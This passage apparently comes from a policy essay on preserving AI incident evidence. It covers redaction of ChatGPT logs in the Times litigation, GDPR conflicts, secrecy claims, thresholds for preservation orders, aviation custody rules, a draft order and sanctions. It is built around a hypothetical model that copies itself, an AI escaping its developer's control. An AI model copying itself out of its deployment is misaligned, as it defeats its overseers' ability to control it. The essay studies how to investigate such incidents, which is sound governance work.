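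But the three safeguards are weaker than they sound. As OpenAI observed, a smaller sample doesn't help the people whose conversations are in it, and a protective order applies only after the publishers' lawyers and experts have access to the text. OpenAI did add its own controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample also left out temporary, deleted and enterprise chats. This protected many of the users who had taken the most care.

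A neutral expert searching a sealed copy could have answered most of both sides' objections. The publishers could have chosen the search terms and changed them after seeing the results, and the expert could have read a few thousand of the unmatched conversations to estimate how many relevant ones the search had missed. American courts may not consider this unless someone suggests it, because the usual test for disclosure weighs cost against benefit in largely economic terms. James Francis, a former magistrate judge in the same court, told Bloomberg Government that asking how much a privacy right is worth is "a very odd question".

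### Nineteen billion redactions

De-identification can also fail by removing too much. In August 2025 OpenAI's witness Vincent Monaco estimated that de-identifying the 20 million conversations would take one engineer three to four weeks at a fifth of their time, which is at most about four working days of labour. The sample that OpenAI delivered in December contained 19 billion redactions, which in Wang's view made it unusable.

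According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI called the redactions "intentionally robust" and said it had "augmented" the AI tool that made them. At a hearing on 15 January 2026, Wang called the volume of redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo them quickly and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). The publishers say that even the second version hid some of their own names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

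Any redaction tool has to balance the risk of missing identifying details against the risk of blacking out harmless words. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 million of the conversations each contain one identifying detail. A tool that catches 99% of them will miss 20,000. If OpenAI set the tool to catch 99.9%, it would miss only 2,000, but it would also black out many more harmless words. A developer that dislikes the disclosure has an incentive to choose the stricter setting.

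The two sides should therefore test the tool on a few thousand conversations, and agree on the settings, before it processes millions. When Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs in March 2026, she told both sides to confer on a protocol for de-identifying them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The custodian should also keep the unredacted originals under seal. OpenAI could correct its first attempt only because it still had the original text.

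### European deletion rights and foreign orders

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and people can ask the company to erase data about them. Article 17 lets the company refuse if it needs the data for legal claims. A company could probably use this exception to keep the accounts named in a complaint, but it would have more trouble justifying an archive of everyone's conversations in case some matter.

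Under the GDPR, a company can cite a legal obligation as its reason for keeping personal data only if the obligation comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so an order from a New York court doesn't qualify. The company would need another ground, such as its legitimate interest in defending itself. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, though the company may have other lawful grounds for a transfer.

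In the US, however, the Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a court can order a company to produce evidence even if a foreign law forbids it. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) concludes from the OpenAI orders that a conflict with privacy law will not by itself excuse deletion, and that companies must show how they can separate or anonymise the data. A developer that misjudges this conflict risks sanctions in New York or, in Europe, a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI and the publishers avoided the conflict by exempting European logs.

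The GDPR already contains something close to a sealed copy. Under Article 18, a person can sometimes require a company to "restrict" data, so that the company may store the data but use them for little except legal claims. The panel could apply the same idea to European logs. A custodian in Europe would hold and search them, and only the relevant conversations would go abroad. A red-line treaty could also serve as the international agreement that Article 48 requires, and EU countries could write the duty to preserve into their own law.

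Sealed weights may also fall under the GDPR. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because people can sometimes extract that data from it. A custodian might therefore receive requests to erase someone's data from a file that it can't read and must not change. The GDPR's exception for legal claims should allow it to refuse while the case lasts, but probably not for long afterwards.

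### When a government says that the model is secret

A government might tell the panel that the model is military, or that its logs are classified. Even if that is true, the government may also benefit from withholding the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold it on grounds of secrecy, though no judge had read it. Decades later, a daughter of one of the victims found a declassified copy, which contained a good deal about poor maintenance but little about secret equipment.

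The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter in *Blaškić* (1997), after Croatia refused to produce military documents. Its appeals judges held that a state could not withhold evidence simply by invoking national security, but they offered safeguards. A single judge could examine the documents in private with only the state present, return the irrelevant ones and let the state black out sensitive passages. A judge can review a memo this way, but would need technical help to examine a model. The panel would have to find an expert with a security clearance whom both the government and the complainant would trust, and there may be very few.

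Arms control offers two other methods. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a surprise inspection can cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off computers, but it must still make every reasonable effort to satisfy inspectors that what it has hidden is not a breach. A government could similarly remove its mission instructions and classified documents from an AI system and let inspectors test the underlying model for self-copying. This would not work if the developer had retrained the model on classified data, because the weights might contain the secrets.

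The second method is a check that reveals only the result. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that could measure a nuclear warhead component behind an "information barrier" and show only a green or red light. The main difficulty was trusting the device. The host feared it might record secrets, while the inspectors feared it might contain a hidden switch that always gave a green light. A sealed computer that tests a classified model and reports only how often the model copied itself would raise the same fears. Both sides would need to inspect the hardware and code beforehand, and the government would probably keep the computer afterwards.

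If a government refuses every form of inspection, the panel must still decide who bears the consequences. In American criminal trials, a judge can let prosecutors replace classified evidence with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. If that would be unfair and the government still won't disclose the evidence, the judge can decide the disputed point against the government or dismiss the charges. The statute of the International Criminal Court lets judges draw inferences when a state withholds evidence on security grounds. A red-line panel could have the same power, but should use it more readily against a government that won't even keep a sealed copy in its own vault, since keeping one would reveal nothing to anyone.

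## What should an order require, and when should it be granted?

The panel in the invented case should require less evidence to seal a copy than to open one, but it still has to decide how much to require for each. Courts, regulators and arbitrators already have tests for comparable orders.

| Order | How strong must the case be? | What risk of loss must the applicant show? | Does the other side get a hearing first? | Main safeguards |
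|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation hold (US) | No test, but a lawsuit must be reasonably foreseeable | None | There is no hearing | Covers only relevant material |
| Regulator's retention order (EU Digital Services Act) | No test, but the documents must be necessary to assess compliance | None | Not required | The company can go to court |
| Preservation order (US) | Usually no separate test | Reason to fear loss, and irreparable harm if it happens | Usually | The judge weighs the burden and can narrow the order later |
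| Arbitrators' preservation order (UNCITRAL Model Law) | A reasonable chance of winning, if the arbitrators think that test appropriate | Harm that money can't repair, with the same latitude | Yes, except for a preliminary order of up to 20 days | The applicant may have to provide security |
| Provisional measures (ICJ) | Plausible rights, and jurisdiction at first sight | A real and imminent risk of irreparable harm | Normally | The Court decides nothing about the breach |
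| Imaging order (England) | Judges differ, from a serious issue to a strong case | Sworn evidence of how likely the material is to disappear | Often not, but a hearing follows within a week or two | An independent expert holds the copies unread |
| Freezing order (England) | A good arguable case | Solid evidence that the defendant will move or hide assets | Usually not, but a hearing follows | Ordinary business continues, and the applicant promises compensation |
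| Search order (England) | Extremely strong, with very serious damage | A real possibility that the defendant will destroy material it clearly has | No, but a hearing follows | An independent solicitor supervises, and the applicant promises compensation |
| Disclosure during a lawsuit (US) | No test, but the material must be relevant and the request proportionate | None | Yes | Redaction and limits on who may read the material |

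More intrusive measures generally require a stronger showing, from the litigation hold up to the search order. Disclosure is the exception, because a party can read its opponent's documents without first proving a strong case. That is tolerable for most documents, since both sides can argue about the request beforehand. Inspecting a frontier model can reveal much more than most documents do, so the panel should require a stronger showing before allowing it.

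A sensible set of rules for the panel would be:

- To order a hold in place, it needs a specific and credible complaint, and reason to think that the listed files bear on it. An ordinary deletion schedule is enough to show the risk of loss.
- To send a sealed copy to an outside custodian, it needs a serious issue to be tried, after hearing the developer, and a reason why a copy on the developer's premises would not be safe enough.
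- To allow inspection, it needs evidence that would justify a breach finding if the developer left it unanswered, and a question that no less revealing test could settle. A developer that wants its model tested to clear its name can consent.

A high threshold for the first step would defeat many good complaints. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha et al., 2026) points out that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for those first affected to obtain. A customer may have a few alarming transcripts, while the developer has the weights and the training data.

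A simple calculation also supports a rising threshold. A measure is worth ordering if

p × r × V > C

where p is the chance that the files will decide the case, r is the reduction in the risk of losing them, V is the value of a correct decision and C is the cost of the measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that V is $1 billion and that a hold costs $200,000 and cuts the risk of loss from 90% to 10%. The hold is then worthwhile if p is above 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

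Sending a sealed copy to a custodian might cut the remaining risk from 10% to 1%. It might cost $11 million: $1 million for storage and guards, plus an expected loss of $10 million from a 1% chance that thieves take a model worth $1 billion. The copy is then worthwhile only if p is above about 12%. If the developer seems likely to defy the hold, and the risk without a copy is therefore 40%, that threshold falls to about 3%, so evidence of bad faith can make up for a weaker case.

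### Fishing and harassment

Low thresholds could help people who want to annoy a competitor or search for evidence of something they can't yet allege. A rival could file a complaint just before a product launch, and a hostile state could file one every month. In its June 2025 objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, OpenAI called the New York order "sweeping, unprecedented" and said it was made without any evidence to justify it. Applicants can also misuse the material they obtain. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the imaging order in *TBD v Simons* proved "unworkable" even before the claimants breached it by searching the copies without consent.

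The TBD claimants could do this because they had access to the copies. A hold in place gives the complainant nothing to read, so they can't use it to steal secrets or find new accusations. Repeated complaints about one model would also add little work, because the same preserved files can serve many complaints. The panel could also require a hearing before acting for anyone whose earlier complaints it had dismissed as baseless.

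Publicity is harder to control, since customers may leave a developer when they learn it is under an order. The Ministry of Justice's model order lets an English judge keep the order unpublished and the parties' names off the public file until the first hearing with both sides. The panel could do the same for the first week.

The objection is strongest for users' logs, because people outside the dispute bear much of the harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data. The panel should therefore require a stronger reason for a broad hold on logs than for a hold on weights, and should consider holding only a sample.

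A federal judge in California took this approach in July 2026, in a dispute over song lyrics. Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to keep 250 million randomly selected records from before 28 January, another 250 million from between then and 24 March, and records containing certain search terms. If something happens in one record in a million, each random sample should contain about 250 examples. But a random sample could easily miss a single act of self-copying in March, so the panel would also need every log from the accounts involved.

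Sampling can start a new dispute over whether the sample is fair. In March 2025 another order against Anthropic barred the company from claiming that the agreed sample did not represent the full six months of data. The panel should settle that question just as early.

### How aviation keeps wreckage safe

Since 1951, air crash investigators have had international rules for protecting evidence that several countries and companies care about. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. *Annex 13* (2024), published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, requires the country where an aircraft crashes to protect the evidence and keep the wreckage in safe custody. The countries that designed, built, registered or operated the aircraft can ask that nobody disturb it until their representatives have inspected it. Rescuers may still move it to free people, prevent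 a fire or remove a danger.

The investigators must be independent of the aviation authorities, and they control the wreckage and the flight recorders. Custody ends as soon as the investigation no longer needs the material. If a country lacks the equipment to read the recorders, it should use another country's. After an ATR 72 crashed in Nepal in January 2023, the recorders went to Singapore. AIN (2023) reported that agencies from Singapore, France, Canada and the EU were supporting the analysis there. A red-line panel could similarly use a secure data centre in a third country.

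*Annex 13* also covers cases where a court and the investigators both want custody of a recorder. A court official can carry it to the laboratory, so the court keeps custody throughout. For weights, an official could hold one share of the key and attend every test.

The first problem with the comparison is that crash investigations exist only to prevent accidents, and must be separate from any proceedings about blame. The authorities normally keep witness statements and cockpit recordings out of other proceedings, which encourages people to talk. A panel that decides breaches can't offer the same protection. A treaty could create a separate safety inquiry that uses the same sealed copy but keeps its interviews from the panel.

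Aircraft wreckage also stays out of service and in the same condition, while a suspect model can keep serving customers and change overnight, and its developer may have dozens of copies. Investigators no longer control wreckage once they return it, but returning a drive does not prove that the custodian kept no copy. Aircraft carry recorders before anything goes wrong, but the most short-lived AI evidence is often available only if someone had already set up logging, according to Dehghantanha et al.

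After a plane crash, the country where it happened usually leads the investigation. If a developer in one country hosts an AI model in a second and the model copies itself to a third, all three countries could claim that role. The treaty would have to specify which country must secure the files first.

### A draft order

Dehghantanha et al. rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears, from processor memory and the full text given to the model to weights and training data. They advise investigators to start with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach. The draft below follows this advice, except that it treats the successor's weights as urgent because they change at every training step.

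Within 12 hours of receiving the order:

1. The developer must switch off every automatic deletion that could affect the listed files, including staff messages set to disappear, and must stop anyone deleting them by hand.
2. It must copy and hash the deployed weights, system prompts, filters, tool permissions and software settings, save and hash a full snapshot of the successor, and lodge all the hashes with the panel.
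3. It must name a senior employee who is responsible for compliance.
4. The complainant must preserve its own records of the incident.

Within seven days:

5. The developer must give the panel a sworn list of where the listed files are, including any held by cloud companies and contractors.
6. The panel will hear both sides. If the case meets the test for outside custody, an independent expert will make two encrypted copies, send one to the custodian and leave the other with the developer.
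7. Nobody may open either copy without the panel's permission.

Within six weeks:

8. The expert must compare the files with the run history, compute records and cloud bills, and report any gaps to the panel and both sides.
9. The developer must explain each gap in a sworn statement within a week of the report.

After that:

10. The panel will review the order every three months and release anything that the complainant can't justify keeping.
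11. The order will expire after a year unless the panel renews it. It will end earlier if 30 days pass after a final decision or a dismissal and nobody appeals.
12. When the order ends, the custodian must return or destroy its copy in front of witnesses from both sides. The panel will keep the hashes.

Twelve hours is tight but realistic, since copying the successor's full snapshot takes nearly eight. Companies can prepare for the first clause by building controls that pause deletion for a particular user, region or product, as Duane Morris advises. A developer without such controls may have to stop deleting everything, which is worse for its users.

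The 30 days in clause 11 protect the right to appeal, because a successful appeal would be worth little if the custodian had already destroyed the evidence. English rules include a shorter grace period. If a claim is automatically struck out, an interim injunction lasts another 14 days, during which the claimant can apply to revive the case.

If a case lasts longer than a year, the panel should also explain publicly why the order is still in force. Air crash investigators have a similar duty to publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident if their final report takes more than 12 months, according to the pilots' federation IFALPA.

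### Safety fixes and further training

The order should let the developer fix a dangerous model immediately and without permission, provided the developer has first saved and hashed the unfixed version and reports the change to the panel within 24 hours. Saving a copy usually wouldn't delay the first fix after the order, because clause 2 already requires one. Before a later fix, copying 2 terabytes would take about an hour.

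If an hour is too long to wait, the developer can switch the model off or block the behaviour with a filter, neither of which changes the weights. Requiring the developer to save the old version before changing the weights closes the gap in Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act.

The panel should not treat a fix as an admission of guilt. American courts generally don't let a party use its opponent's later repair to prove fault, partly because people might otherwise put off repairs. A developer that feared a fix would be used against it might leave a dangerous model running for the whole year.

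Each report should record when the change took effect and which weights, prompts and settings were in use before and after it. Dehghantanha et al. describe "model version attestation" as a missing capability. It would provide a verifiable record of the exact version and settings that produced a behaviour. Without this record, an outsider may test a model that the provider has silently updated since the incident.

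Training of the successor can continue too. The developer should save its weights daily and a full snapshot weekly, and lodge a hash each time. For a 90-day run, these files would total about 360 terabytes and cost roughly $87,000 a year to store online at the rates used earlier. If the developer decides to train the self-copying out of the successor, it should save an extra full snapshot immediately beforehand.

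The order should require a change log for the successor, because snapshots alone would not show why it changed. Ezell and colleagues recommend such a log for every new version, covering the training data, feedback and methods behind the update. The order should also require the transcripts from any training exercise in which the model could have copied itself.

### Who pays, and who compensates

The developer should pay to keep its own files, as companies already do under a litigation hold. A fund financed by treaty members, or by a levy on licensed developers, should pay the custodian and the independent expert, so that neither side employs them. The fund should also cover the reasonable costs of cloud companies that have to help, although the English model order makes the applicant pay them. At the end of the case, the panel could recover these costs from a developer it finds in breach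 or from a complainant that acted dishonestly.

It is harder to decide what compensation the applicant should owe if the complaint fails. Under the English model order, the applicant promises to compensate outsiders as well as the respondent for their losses, and the judge can require a bank guarantee to back that promise. Few charities or whistleblowers could provide a guarantee large enough to cover a frontier developer's losses.

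The Civil Procedure Rule Committee's lighter rule for some environmental claims is a better model. It applies only if the claimant needs the injunction both to avert serious environmental harm and "to preserve the factual basis of the proceedings", and the judge must arrange a prompt hearing. A preservation order in an AI case is also meant to protect the facts, and a prompt hearing limits the developer's losses.

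An honest complainant should owe the developer nothing for a hold or a sealed copy, even if the complaint fails. One who knowingly made false allegations should compensate the developer in full. This is somewhat unfair to an innocent developer that loses customers because of an honest mistake, but most complainants would be unable to apply if they were liable for such losses. The panel should still require the usual promise to compensate the developer from anyone who wants a ban on selling or using the model, because such a ban can cause far larger losses.

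The worst loss would be a theft from the custodian, which would not be the complainant's fault. If the yearly risk of theft is 1%, fully insuring a model worth $1 billion would cost at least $10 million a year. Treaty members could instead guarantee compensation up to a fixed limit. With a limit of $100 million, the expected cost would be $1 million a year for each model, but the developer would bear the rest of the loss. The panel therefore has another reason to leave the copy with a developer it has no particular grounds to distrust.

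### If someone disobeys

In February 2026, OpenAI accused xAI, which was suing it, of destroying relevant communications (OpenAI, 2026). It argued that xAI had a duty to keep them, that xAI's conduct was culpable and that the loss had harmed OpenAI's defence. It also asked the court to treat inadequate answers about disappearing messages as admissions. Each of these points can take months to argue.

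The draft order would shorten any dispute over a lost file, because its list establishes which files the developer had to preserve and the employee it names has to explain the loss. The panel should presume that losing a listed file harmed the other side unless the developer can show that other evidence makes up for it. The consequences should then depend on how the file was lost.

| What happened | What the panel should do |
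|---|---|
| The developer lost a file by accident and reported it promptly | Make it pay to recover or replace the file, and draw no inference |
| It carelessly left a deletion schedule running | Fine it for each day of delay, and consider an adverse inference |
| It deliberately destroyed a file or lied about one | Treat the fact that the file would have helped to settle as proved unless other evidence contradicts it, and impose a fine at least as large as the one for the breach |
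| It refused to let the expert make a sealed copy | Fine it daily, and ask the national regulator to suspend its licence to train large models |
| A cloud company knowingly helped it disobey | Fine the cloud company separately |

If the developer destroyed the only checkpoint from the week in which the self-copying appeared, the panel could presume that the checkpoint would have shown the behaviour. The panel would still need other evidence, such as reward signals or staff messages, to decide whether the developer had taught the model to copy itself. The complainant should face the same consequences if it destroys its own records.
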